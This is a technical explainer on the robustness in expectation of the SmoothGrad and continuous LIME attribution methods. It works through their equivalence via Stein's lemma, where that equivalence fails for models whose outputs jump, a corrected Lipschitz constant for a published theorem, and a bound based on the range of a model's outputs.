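# Robustness in expectation of SmoothGrad and continuous LIME: what the guarantees require and where they weaken

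## What the two methods compute and what "robust in expectation" means

SmoothGrad and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are feature attribution methods, which explain a single prediction of a trained machine learning model without changing the model. They take one input, such as a photograph or a loan applicant's record, and return a number for each feature (each pixel, or each entry in the record) that measures how strongly it influences the model's output. Both methods sample many slightly altered copies of the input and evaluate the model on each. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients on the copies, while LIME fits a simple model to the original model's predictions on them. Continuous LIME (C-LIME) is a simplified version of LIME. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based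 Explanations* and proved that its explanations, like SmoothGrad's, change only gradually with the input when the number of copies is large.

### Similar inputs, different explanations

Explanations do not change gradually by default. From 2017 on, researchers showed that two inputs that a person cannot tell apart, and that the model classifies identically, can get very different explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, that a network named SqueezeNet classified correctly. They explained each prediction with three methods, one of them the plain gradient, then altered the photographs slightly and explained them again. The crudest alteration moved every pixel up or down by 8 intensity levels at random. The predicted labels stayed the same and the model's confidence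 barely changed, yet for all three methods, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Alterations of the same size that were optimised to change the explanations changed them more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, which the network still labelled correctly, the explanation shifted to the cloud above the truck.

LIME was not among the three methods, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Around each test input, they searched for the nearby point at which the explanation changed most relative to the distance moved. On images of handwritten digits, every method they tried did poorly, and LIME did worst. These experiments are old and used small networks, but newer papers report similar problems. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes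 gradient-based attributions as often unreliable, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) left LIME out of its main analysis after LIME scored below 0.50, the paper's threshold for high instability, on two tabular datasets.

The instability may come from the model rather than the method. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct at both inputs and differs because the network behaves differently there. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives, so only a linear model avoids this entirely. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds to the usual robustness measures, which largely ignore how much the model's outputs differ between the two inputs. Their objection is reasonable, because an explanation that stayed the same while the model's behaviour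 changed would describe the model less well. The instability is still a problem for a clinician who uses the highlighted region to choose where to take a biopsy, which is the sort of use that worried Ghorbani and colleagues.

### SmoothGrad

Let f be the output to be explained, such as the score of one class, and let x be an input with d features. The gradient ∇f(x) is the list of d partial derivatives of f at x. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes. Used as an explanation, the gradient shows which features the output is most sensitive to at x. It can miss an important feature where the output has levelled off, because the feature's derivative can be near zero there. This problem is called saturation.

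Maps of the plain gradient look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, input), and the gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In one check they moved an image along a short line towards a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image on the way correctly, while the derivatives for the pixel they were tracking swung up and down. If the gradient at one point is that erratic, a local average should be more meaningful, and SmoothGrad estimates one:

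$$SG_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i), \qquad a_i \sim N(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

The notation N(x, σ²I) stands for x plus Gaussian noise, independent for each feature and with the same standard deviation σ, the noise width. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a noise width σ and a sample size n.
2. Add fresh noise to x, n times over, to get n perturbed samples.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each perturbed sample.
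4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that σ should be 10–20% of the range of pixel values and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar values, with about 50 samples and a σ of 5–20%.

The theory applies to SmoothGrad only when the gradients are averaged with their signs, as Agarwal and colleagues do. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from the absolute values of the gradients, but taking absolute values before averaging changes the result, since gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0 while their absolute values average to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the mean of f over noisy copies of x, whereas an average of absolute values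 is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Anyone who prefers to display absolute values can take them after averaging, which never moves two explanations further apart.

### LIME and C-LIME

LIME needs no gradients, only the ability to query the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of f at x as the simple model g that best imitates f nearby:

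$$\mathrm{LIME}(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here z is a perturbed sample and z′ a simplified description of it in zeros and ones: this word is present or absent, this patch of the image is visible or greyed out. The weight π_x(z) falls as z gets further from x, G is a family of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. With linear models as the family, the steps are these:

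1. Generate n perturbed samples around x.
2. Query the model on each of them.
3. Weight each sample by its closeness to x.
4. Select at most K features, and fit a linear model to the predictions by weighted least squares.
5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

For tabular data the software adds something of its own. According to the documentation of the lime package, it sorts every continuous feature into quartiles unless the user turns this off. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what follows from that: the linear model receives only the information whether a sample falls into the same quartile as x, feature by feature. C-LIME dispenses with all this and fits an ordinary linear regression to the raw feature values:

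$$\text{C-LIME}_n(x) = \arg\min_{g\ \text{linear}}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(a_i) - g(a_i)\big)^2, \qquad a_i \sim N(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

The explanation is the vector of coefficients of g, without the intercept.

| | LIME package, tabular defaults | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the fit | Zeros and ones: same quartile as x, or not | The continuous values themselves |
| Perturbed samples | A random quartile per feature, then a truncated Gaussian inside it | Gaussian centred on x, one σ for all features |
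| Weights | Fall with the number of features in a different quartile from x | Constant |
| Simple model | Ridge regression, which the user can replace | Linear only |
| Regulariser | Ridge penalty, plus feature selection | None |

Of these differences, default LIME's use of quartiles matters most. Agarwal and colleagues justify the constant weights by noting that Gaussian samples centred on x already cluster near it, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that the ridge penalty makes virtually no difference at the package's default of 5,000 samples. But Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, sampling noise aside, default LIME gives the same explanation to any two inputs that fall in the same quartile for every feature. Two inputs on either side of a quartile boundary, however close, are likely to get quite different explanations.

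Their formula for linear models lets us work out by hand the case f(x) = x, with a single feature whose data spread evenly from −4 to 4. The quartiles have midpoints −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the LIME coefficient is 4/3 of the midpoint of whichever quartile contains x, so it is −1.33 just below zero and +1.33 just above. C-LIME returns the model's slope, which is 1, on both sides. The LIME coefficient is defensible as a measure of the effect of lying in that quartile rather than the others, since values just below zero do pull the output below its average. But even for this very simple model, it jumps by 2.67 between points on either side of zero, however close together they are.

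A guarantee for C-LIME therefore does not cover the standard LIME package. A user can approximate C-LIME through the package's options by turning off quartile discretisation and feature selection, centring the samples on the instance, and supplying a constant weighting function and an unregularised linear regression. The package scales its noise to each feature's standard deviation in the training data, so using a single σ for every feature also requires standardised data.

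### The Lipschitz constant

To turn "changes only gradually" into a number, Agarwal and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant. Let h(x) be the explanation at input x. Then h is L-Lipschitz if

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x',$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line length. L is the most by which the explanation can change per unit of change in the input. For example:

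- x = (1.0, 2.0) has the explanation (0.50, 0.30).
- x′ = (1.0, 2.1) has the explanation (0.53, 0.34).

The inputs are 0.1 apart and the explanations 0.05 apart, so L is at least 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. A proof that L = 0.5 guarantees that any two inputs 0.1 apart have explanations at most 0.05 apart.

A search for bad pairs can therefore only raise the estimate of L, and establishing an upper limit requires a proof. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran such a search within a small neighbourhood of each input. Because LIME was slow, they allowed only 40 evaluations per input, so the search may well have missed worse pairs. They also preferred a local constant for each neighbourhood, because nobody expects similar explanations for very distant inputs. The global constant in the definition above is stricter, and it can be larger than necessary for regions where the model is well behaved.

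A small L also does not indicate fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches the model's behavior near the input. For example, a method that returns the same vector for every input has L = 0 but explains nothing about the model.

### Expected and sampled explanations

A single ReLU unit shows how averaging changes L and where a finite average falls short. For the one-feature model f(x) = max(0, x), the plain gradient is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it jumps at zero and has no finite Lipschitz constant. If SmoothGrad with σ = 1 averages over infinitely many perturbed samples, the average gradient at x is the probability that x plus noise is positive, which is 0.46 at x = −0.1 and 0.54 at x = 0.1. This average changes continuously, with a slope of at most 0.4 per unit. It is the expected explanation, and a method is *robust in expectation* if its expected explanation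 has a finite Lipschitz constant.

Users compute a sampled explanation rather than its limit, the expected explanation. Here the sampled explanation is the share of n noisy copies that are positive. At n = 50 it scatters around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.07. The gap between two independent runs at the same input then has a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is more than the 0.08 separating the expected explanations at −0.1 and 0.1. Reusing the same 50 noise values for every input removes the scatter between runs, but it makes the sampled explanation a step function with 50 jumps of 0.02 each, which has no finite Lipschitz constant either. A theorem about the expected explanation therefore applies to the sampled one only with a bound on the distance between the two. This distance matters in practice. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the most frequent criticism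 of LIME is that repeated runs give different results.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same Gaussian noise have the same expected explanation, even though SmoothGrad needs gradients and C-LIME needs only predictions. They also prove that both methods are robust in expectation if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds a finite gradient bound M. The constant L grows with M, shrinks as σ grows, and does not depend on the number of features d. For each method, they derive a sample size n at which the sampled explanation lies within a tolerance ε of the expected one, except with a failure probability δ. For SmoothGrad, n is proportional to (M/ε)² ln(d/δ). For C-LIME, the result applies to models with outputs between −1 and 1, and n has an extra factor of d and also depends on σ and the length of x. Together, these results imply that two sampled explanations,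 at inputs x and x′, differ by at most L‖x − x′‖ + 2ε, except with a probability of at most 2δ. Taking more samples does not reduce the first term, and halving the second requires four times as many.

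## Checking that the model meets the assumptions

The equivalence of SmoothGrad and C-LIME rests on a formula that both expected explanations are supposed to share. Agarwal and colleagues state it as their first theorem, for any function f, any input x and any invertible covariance matrix Σ:

$$SG_\Sigma(x) = \text{C-LIME}_\Sigma(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)), \qquad a \sim N(x, \Sigma)$$

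The diagonal of the noise covariance matrix Σ holds the noise variance of each feature, and the other entries hold the covariances between features. The vector cov(a, f(a)) holds the covariance between each feature and the output across the perturbed samples. If every feature has independent noise with standard deviation σ, then Σ is σ²I and the explanation for feature i is cov(a_i, f(a))/σ².

C-LIME satisfies this formula for practically every model, but SmoothGrad satisfies it only if the model's output has no jumps. The theorem does not state this condition, and decision trees and models that output hard class labels violate it.

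### C-LIME: least squares

With infinitely many samples, C-LIME chooses the weights w and the intercept b that minimise the average of (wᵀa + b − f(a))². The solution takes four steps:

1. Set the derivative with respect to b to zero. Since the samples average to x, this gives b = E[f(a)] − wᵀx.
2. Set the derivatives with respect to w to zero, which gives E[aaᵀ]w + bx = E[f(a)a].
3. Insert b and collect terms: (E[aaᵀ] − xxᵀ)w = E[f(a)a] − E[f(a)]x.
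4. The bracket on the left is Σ and the right-hand side is cov(a, f(a)), so w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)).

No derivative of f occurs anywhere. The argument needs only a finite variance of f(a), which every model with bounded outputs has.

The linear fit does need an intercept. For a model that always outputs 1, with samples a drawn around x = 2 with σ = 1, the best line through the origin has slope E[a]/E[a²] = 2/5. A fit without an intercept would therefore assign 0.4 to a feature that has no effect. Software that fits no intercept must subtract x from the samples first. Agarwal and colleagues include the intercept in this derivation, but the proof of their sample-size result for C-LIME uses the uncentred formula without one.

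### SmoothGrad: Stein's lemma

For SmoothGrad, the link between gradients and covariances is Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables. *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) derives it by integration by parts. For a single feature, let p be the density of N(x, σ²):

1. Differentiate the density: p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ².
2. Write the covariance as ∫ f(a)(a − x)p(a) da and substitute step 1, which gives −σ² ∫ f(a)p′(a) da.
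3. Integrate by parts to move the derivative from p to f. The boundary term vanishes because p falls to zero so quickly, which leaves σ² ∫ f′(a)p(a) da = σ²E[f′(a)].
4. Divide by σ². The average derivative E[f′(a)], which is SmoothGrad's expected explanation, equals cov(a, f(a))/σ².

With several features and independent noise, the same steps apply to one feature at a time with the others held fixed, followed by an average over the others. Correlated noise is a linear transformation of independent noise, so the same argument covers it. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) derives the same identity by solving an unweighted, unregularised least-squares fit on Gaussian samples, also using Stein's lemma as the last step.

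A linear model f(x) = θᵀx + b is a good test of both derivations and of any code that implements them. Its gradient is θ everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns θ even from a single sample. For C-LIME, cov(a, θᵀa + b) = Σθ, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives θ. Agarwal and colleagues state the result more loosely, as k(x)θ for some factor k(x), but for a linear model the factor is 1. The looser form is useful for models such as logistic regression, which pass a linear score through a curve. For these models, k(x) is the average slope of the curve over the noisy copies of x, so explanations at different inputs all point in the direction of θ and get shorter where the predicted probability levels off.

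### Where "any function" fails

Agarwal and colleagues state Stein's lemma for any function whose partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average size. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions that a random sample hits with probability zero. These conditions are too weak, as a simple classifier shows: f(x) = 1 if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The derivative of this step function is 0 at every point except x = 0, where no sample ever lands exactly. SmoothGrad therefore returns 0 at every input, whatever the noise width and the sample size. For C-LIME, write a = x + σz with z standard normal, and let φ be the standard normal density. Then

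$$\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \sigma\,E\big[z\,\mathbf{1}(z > -x/\sigma)\big] = \sigma\,\varphi(x/\sigma), \qquad \text{C-LIME}(x) = \frac{\varphi(x/\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

At x = 0 this is 0.399/σ. With σ = 1, it falls to 0.242 at x = 1 and to 0.004 at x = 3. The function meets every condition of the printed lemma, yet the two methods give different results, and taking more samples will not remove the difference.

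C-LIME gives the more sensible answer, φ(x/σ)/σ, because this is exactly the slope of the smoothed model. The smoothed model is the average of f over noisy copies of x, which here is the probability that a noisy copy is positive. In general, the smoothed model is ∫ f(a)p(a) da, where x enters only through the density p, so we can differentiate with respect to x without differentiating f. This gives Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), which is C-LIME's expected explanation. C-LIME's expected explanation is therefore always the gradient of the smoothed model, while SmoothGrad's equals that gradient only for models without jumps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* equates signed SmoothGrad with that gradient whenever f is locally integrable and its gradient grows at most polynomially. The step function meets this condition too, so the condition is also too weak.

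A constant zero would make a user suspicious, but the error is harder to notice in a function that has both slopes and jumps, such as f(x) = x if |x| > 1, and 0 otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 1, SmoothGrad returns 0.32, the share of samples that land on the sloping parts, while C-LIME returns 0.80. The 0.48 difference comes from the jumps at −1 and 1, which SmoothGrad leaves out.

Statisticians know this problem from regression methods that select variables, whose fitted values jump when the selection changes. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) extends Stein's lemma to such functions. For one feature, with jumps of height J_k at the points t_k, the corrected identity is

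$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))}{\sigma^2} = E[f'(a)] + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k \varphi\!\left(\frac{t_k - x}{\sigma}\right) J_k$$

The left-hand side is C-LIME and the first term on the right is SmoothGrad, so the sum over the jumps is the difference between them. A jump contributes most when it is large and lies within about one noise width of x. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (Mikkelsen and Hansen, 2016) proves a version for many dimensions, in which the correction is an integral over the surfaces where the function jumps. These surfaces contribute even though they have zero volume.

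### The condition that is needed

For functions without jumps, *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* requires the function to be continuous, to have a gradient with finite average length, and to be absolutely continuous in each feature for almost every setting of the other features. Absolute continuity is slightly stronger than continuity. By the definition in *Fast approximations of the Jeffreys divergence between univariate Gaussian mixture models* (2021), for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that over any finite set of separate intervals with total length below δ, the function's absolute changes add up to less than ε. Stein's lemma only needs this to hold on every bounded interval. In practice, this means that the change in f between two points equals the integral of its derivative. The step function fails this condition because it rises by 1 from −1 to 1 while its derivative integrates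 to 0.

Kinks do no harm. A ReLU unit also rises by 1 between −1 and 1, and its derivative integrates to 1. A ReLU network is continuous and made of linear pieces, so Mikkelsen and Hansen's correction vanishes. Networks with smooth activation functions satisfy the condition too, as long as the gradient has a finite average length. The following do not:

- **Decision trees**, including random forests and boosted trees. A tree's output is constant between splits and jumps at each one.
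- **Hard class labels.** The output jumps at the decision boundary, even if the network behind it is smooth.
- **Quantised outputs**, such as a probability that an interface rounds to two decimals.
- **Networks with a discrete choice inside**, for example a layer that sends each input to one of several subnetworks. The output can jump wherever the choice changes.

Some violations affect the explanations more than others. Rounding the output to two decimals changes it by at most 0.005, which shifts a C-LIME coefficient by at most 0.004/σ, but it makes the output's gradient useless. For hard labels, the best remedy is to explain the class score instead, if the interface provides it.

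C-LIME remains informative for trees. Suppose a credit model raises an applicant's score from 0.2 to 0.7 at an income of 30,000, and the noise width is 5,000. An applicant who earns 32,000 gets a coefficient of 0.037 per thousand, and one who earns 45,000 gets 0.0004, because almost none of the second applicant's noisy copies fall below 30,000. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the expected explanation of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their explanations, so an ensemble's C-LIME coefficients are the weighted sum of its trees' coefficients. The robustness theorem does not carry over as stated, because a tree's gradient bound M is 0, which would imply that C-LIME returns the same explanation everywhere. C-LIME is still robust in expectation for models with bounded outputs, but the proof has to use the range of the outputs instead of the gradient.

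When the architecture is unfamiliar, a user with gradient access can test for jumps by integrating the gradient along the straight line between two inputs and comparing the result with the difference between the two predictions. Integrated Gradients, another attribution method, computes this integral feature by feature, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the required match as its completeness property. A mismatch that persists as the steps along the line get finer indicates a jump. The test covers only the lines tried, so passing it does not rule out jumps elsewhere.

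The experiments of Agarwal and colleagues could not have exposed the problem because they included no model with jumps. They compared SmoothGrad and C-LIME on networks with two layers of 10 nodes and the ELU activation, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, trained on one simulated dataset and two real ones. With σ = 1, the average distance between the two methods' outputs shrank on all three datasets as the sample size grew, and about 100 samples were enough for close agreement. These results are good evidence for the theorem on smooth models.

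### Features, noise and access

The theory takes every feature to be a real number. Agarwal and colleagues dropped the categorical features from both real datasets, leaving 15 features in the company bankruptcy dataset. If categorical features are perturbed as though they were continuous, the formula still holds, but the explanation describes the network's behavior on inputs that cannot occur, such as one 0.37 of the way between two categories. It is better to hold the categorical features at their actual values and perturb only the rest. The results then apply to the model as a function of the continuous features, so the robustness guarantee covers only changes in those features.

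Both methods must use the same Gaussian noise, centred on x. For a ReLU unit at x = 0.5, the expected explanation is 0.69 with σ = 1 but almost exactly 1 with σ = 0.1, so comparing the methods at different noise widths does not test the theorem. Step 1 of Stein's lemma holds only for a Gaussian density. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, both methods give 3σ² with Gaussian noise, but with uniform noise between −1 and 1, SmoothGrad gives 1 and C-LIME gives 0.6.

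Clipping the noisy copies to the valid range of pixel values has a similar effect. For f(x) = x and a pixel at its maximum, the C-LIME coefficient drops from 1 to 0.5 if the code clips each copy before querying the model but fits the line to the unclipped noise, because half of the copies no longer change the output. SmoothGrad still returns 1, since the gradient is 1 at every clipped copy.

The equivalence holds for any invertible Σ, so the noise can have a different width for each feature, as it does when the LIME package scales the noise to each feature's spread. But Agarwal and colleagues prove robustness only for a single σ.

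The equivalence is most useful when the model's gradient is unavailable. For a smooth or ReLU network behind an interface that returns only scores, C-LIME estimates the explanation that SmoothGrad would give, but it needs more samples than SmoothGrad.

### Adding an L2 penalty

Ridge regression, the default in the LIME package, adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average squared error. The least-squares steps barely change, and Agarwal and colleagues obtain

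$$\text{C-LIME}_{\Sigma,\lambda}(x) = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

If Σ is σ²I, the penalty multiplies every coefficient by σ²/(σ² + λ), so their ranking and signs stay the same. The Lipschitz constant falls by the same factor, but this doesn't make the explanation more robust, because the explanation shrinks by that factor too.

When the noise variances are unequal, the penalty can change the ranking of the features. For a linear model with θ = (1, 2), noise variances of 1 and 0.01, and λ = 0.1, the coefficients become 0.91 and 0.18, so the less influential feature ranks first.

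Users can easily overlook that λ depends on the sample size. Ridge software usually adds its penalty α to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their average, so λ = α/n, as Tan and colleagues note for LIME. With α = 1 and σ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.33 at 50 samples and 0.98 at 5,000. A user who compares such a fit with SmoothGrad at n = 50 would see a threefold difference unrelated to the model.

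Small sample weights greatly increase the penalty's effect. Tan and colleagues examined LIME for images, where a sample's weight falls with the number of missing patches. With 20 patches, a typical sample has half of them missing, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ at the default kernel width of 0.25. A sample with one missing patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 samples in 100,000 have one or none missing. Unlike in tabular LIME, the penalty then dominates the fit and pulls the explanation towards zero. C-LIME avoids this problem because its weights are constant.

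Whether a sparse variant stays robust depends on the method used to make it sparse. If Σ is σ²I, an L1 penalty moves every coefficient of the expected explanation towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. This operation is continuous, so it preserves robustness. LIME's other method, keeping only the K strongest features, is not continuous. When two features tie for last place, a tiny change in the input can change which one is kept, and the explanation jumps.

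### Absolute and squared gradients

Many users of SmoothGrad average the absolute values or the squares of the gradients, and neither version matches C-LIME. For f(x) = x²/2 at x = 0 with σ = 1, the gradient at a noisy copy equals the noise. The signed average and the C-LIME coefficient are both 0, but the absolute values average 0.80 and the squares average 1. Even on a linear model, these versions return |θ| and θ², so the signs of θ are lost.

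The average squared gradient equals the square of the signed average plus the variance of the gradient over the noisy copies. A high squared score can therefore come from a feature with a steady effect or from one whose effect keeps changing direction near x. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the variance as a separate explanation method called VarGrad.

Robustness in expectation still holds when SmoothGrad averages the absolute values or squares of the gradients. The proof by Agarwal and colleagues works for the Gaussian average of any vector whose length has a finite bound. Taking absolute values does not change a gradient's length, so the bound is still M, and for squares it is M². Users of either version can therefore rely on the robustness result, but they cannot substitute C-LIME when gradients are unavailable.

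### Which results apply to which model

Robustness in expectation through M also requires the gradient to have a finite maximum length. A feed-forward ReLU network always satisfies this, because it has finitely many linear pieces. A smooth model may not satisfy it. For example, the gradient of f(x) = x² grows without limit, so the theorem does not cover this function, even though both methods return 2x.

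If the interface returns only labels, the input's distance from the decision boundary also matters. When the input is three standard deviations of the noise from a straight boundary, only about 1 noisy copy in 740 gets a different label, so C-LIME on a few hundred samples will often return exactly zero for every feature.

| Model | Jumps in the output | Equivalence | Robustness in expectation | Method to use |
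|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth network, explained through its scores | None | Holds | Both methods, if M is finite | SmoothGrad, or C-LIME without gradient access |
| ReLU network, explained through its scores | None, only kinks | Holds | Both methods | SmoothGrad, or C-LIME without gradient access |
| Tree ensemble | At every split | Fails: SmoothGrad is 0 everywhere | C-LIME, through the range of the outputs instead of M | C-LIME |
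| Label-only interface | At the decision boundary | Fails: no usable gradient | C-LIME, through the range of the outputs instead of M | C-LIME, for inputs near the boundary |

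## Calculating how robust the expected explanation is

A user who knows a model's gradient bound M and the noise width σ can calculate a Lipschitz constant for the expected explanation. Agarwal and colleagues give this constant in their second theorem, for SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same σ for every feature:

$$L = \frac{M}{2\sigma}$$

With M = 2 and σ = 0.5, the published formula gives L = 2, so the expected explanations of two inputs 0.1 apart should differ by at most 0.2. The formula has the right dependence on M and σ, but its numerical factor is too small. The correct value of L is √(2/π)·M/σ, or about 0.80M/σ. This is 1.6 times the published value, so the bound in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.32.

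### The proof

SmoothGrad averages the same gradient function at every input. Only the cloud of noisy copies moves, so two nearby inputs get similar explanations because their clouds mostly overlap. Let p and q be the densities of the noisy copies of x and x′, and let D be the distance between x and x′. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Write the difference between the two explanations as ∫ ∇f(a)(p(a) − q(a)) da.
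2. Since no gradient is longer than M, the length of this difference is at most M ∫ |p(a) − q(a)| da.
3. Measure how far apart the clouds are by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over samples from p. For two Gaussians with the same σ, it equals D²/(2σ²).
4. Apply Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), here D/(2σ). The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event.
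5. Multiply by M to get MD/(2σ).

Agarwal and colleagues also use the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence between the gradients at the two sets of noisy copies is therefore no larger than that between the copies themselves. The number of features d does not enter the calculation, because the KL divergence between the copies depends only on D and σ.

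The proof is for SmoothGrad, and Agarwal and colleagues extend it to C-LIME using the equivalence of the two methods. The result for C-LIME therefore requires a model without jumps.

### The missing factor of two

The error is in the move from step 4 to step 5, where Agarwal and colleagues treat the integral of |p − q| as the total variation distance. It is twice that distance. If two clouds do not overlap, their total variation distance is 1 while the integral is 2. The explanations can then differ by 2M, since the gradient may have length M at both inputs and point in opposite directions. Restoring the factor of 2 gives L = M/σ.

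The function f(x) = |x| shows that the published constant fails, and not just its proof. The derivative is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so M = 1. SmoothGrad's expected explanation is the probability that a noisy copy is positive minus the probability that it is negative:

$$SG(x) = 2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1,$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With σ = 1, the explanation is 0 at x = 0 and 0.383 at x = 0.5. It changes at a rate of 0.77 per unit, while the published theorem allows at most 0.5.

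The kink at zero does not explain the discrepancy. If we replace |x| with √(x² + 0.0001), which rounds off the kink, the gradient exists everywhere and never exceeds 1, but the figure of 0.383 changes by less than 0.001. The function |x| is not exotic either, since a network with two ReLU units computes it exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Pinsker's inequality is slightly loose for Gaussians, so M/σ is somewhat larger than necessary. We can calculate the integral exactly instead. The density p is larger than q on x's side of the midpoint between the inputs and smaller on the other side, which gives

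$$\|SG(x) - SG(x')\|_2 \;\le\; 2M\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{M}{\sigma}\,D$$

The expression on the right is the Lipschitz bound, with constant 0.80M/σ. No smaller constant works for every model, because the slope of SG for f(x) = |x| at zero is exactly √(2/π)/σ. The expression in the middle is tighter when the inputs are far apart, since it never exceeds 2M.

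The same constant appears in work on optimisation, where smoothing helps to minimise functions with kinks. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) bounds the change in a smoothed function's gradient by 2L₀/(u√(2π)) per unit of distance, which is 0.80M/σ when L₀ is written as M and u as σ. The paper then rounds its bound up to L₀/u, the same bound that the corrected Pinsker argument gives.

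Another version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues contains a longer proof without Pinsker's inequality. It changes the input one feature at a time and gives the constant √(2/π)·d·M/σ. This constant is sharp for a single feature, which contradicts the use of M/(2σ) for |x|. For many features, the factor d is unnecessary and appears only because the proof treats the features separately.

With the corrected constant, both methods are still robust in expectation for a model with a finite M and no jumps. Numerical claims based on M/(2σ) need that value multiplied by 1.6. In the bound on the difference between two sampled explanations, L‖x − x′‖ + 2ε, only the first term changes.

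For each test input, Agarwal and colleagues drew 10 neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature and recorded the largest change in the explanation. They did not calculate M and compare that change with the bound, so their experiments did not test the constant.

### When the constant can be smaller

Some models satisfy the published bound. Adding a linear function to a model shifts every gradient by the same vector and leaves the differences between explanations unchanged. Robustness therefore depends on how much the gradients vary, not on their length. If all gradients lie within a distance R of some fixed vector, then L = 0.80R/σ.

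A linear model has R = 0, so its explanation never changes, however large M is. A one-feature model that never decreases has derivatives between 0 and M, all within M/2 of the midpoint, which gives L = 0.40M/σ. The single ReLU unit is such a model, and its expected explanation has a slope of at most 0.4 when σ = 1. Testing only increasing functions would not have revealed the error.

The argument also works when each feature has its own noise width. D/σ then becomes the distance between the inputs after dividing each feature's change by that feature's noise width. The single constant that covers all directions is 0.80M divided by the smallest noise width.

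### A bound from the range of the outputs

M is often unknown or very large, and it is useless for decision trees. But many models have a known output range, which is enough to calculate how robust C-LIME's expected explanation is. This is because the expected explanation is the gradient of the smoothed model, which involves no derivative of the model itself.

Differentiating once more shows how fast the explanation changes. Let u be a direction of length 1, and let t be the noise along u, measured in units of σ. The second derivative of the smoothed model along u is

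$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,E\big[f(a)\,(t^2 - 1)\big]$$

The factor t² − 1 is negative when |t| < 1 and positive when |t| > 1, and it averages to zero. For outputs between 0 and 1, the expression is largest if the model returns 1 wherever |t| > 1 and 0 elsewhere. The average is then 2φ(1) = 0.484, with φ the standard normal density. Swapping the zeros and ones gives −0.484, so for every such model

$$L \le \frac{0.484}{\sigma^2}$$

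No smaller constant works here either, because a model can produce these outputs. For outputs with a range of width B, the bound is 0.484B/σ². It covers random forests, boosted trees and hard class labels, as well as SmoothGrad if the model has no jumps.

Suppose a network returns a probability and has M = 100, and the user chooses σ = 0.1:

- The published constant M/(2σ) gives L = 500.
- The corrected constant 0.80M/σ gives L = 798.
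- The range of the outputs gives L = 48.

For inputs 0.01 apart, the explanations can thus differ by at most 0.48 according to the output range, but by 8.0 according to M. The bound from the output range is smaller whenever σ is above 0.61/M, which is 0.006 in this example. If M is only 1, as it can be for a constrained network, the bound from M is smaller, because 0.80M/σ is 8.0 and the output range still gives 48. A user who knows both M and the output range can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one.

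The bound does not apply to logits (unnormalised class scores), because they have no fixed range. It does apply to probabilities, but explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the explanation, because the probability levels off near 0 or 1 even when the logit keeps changing.

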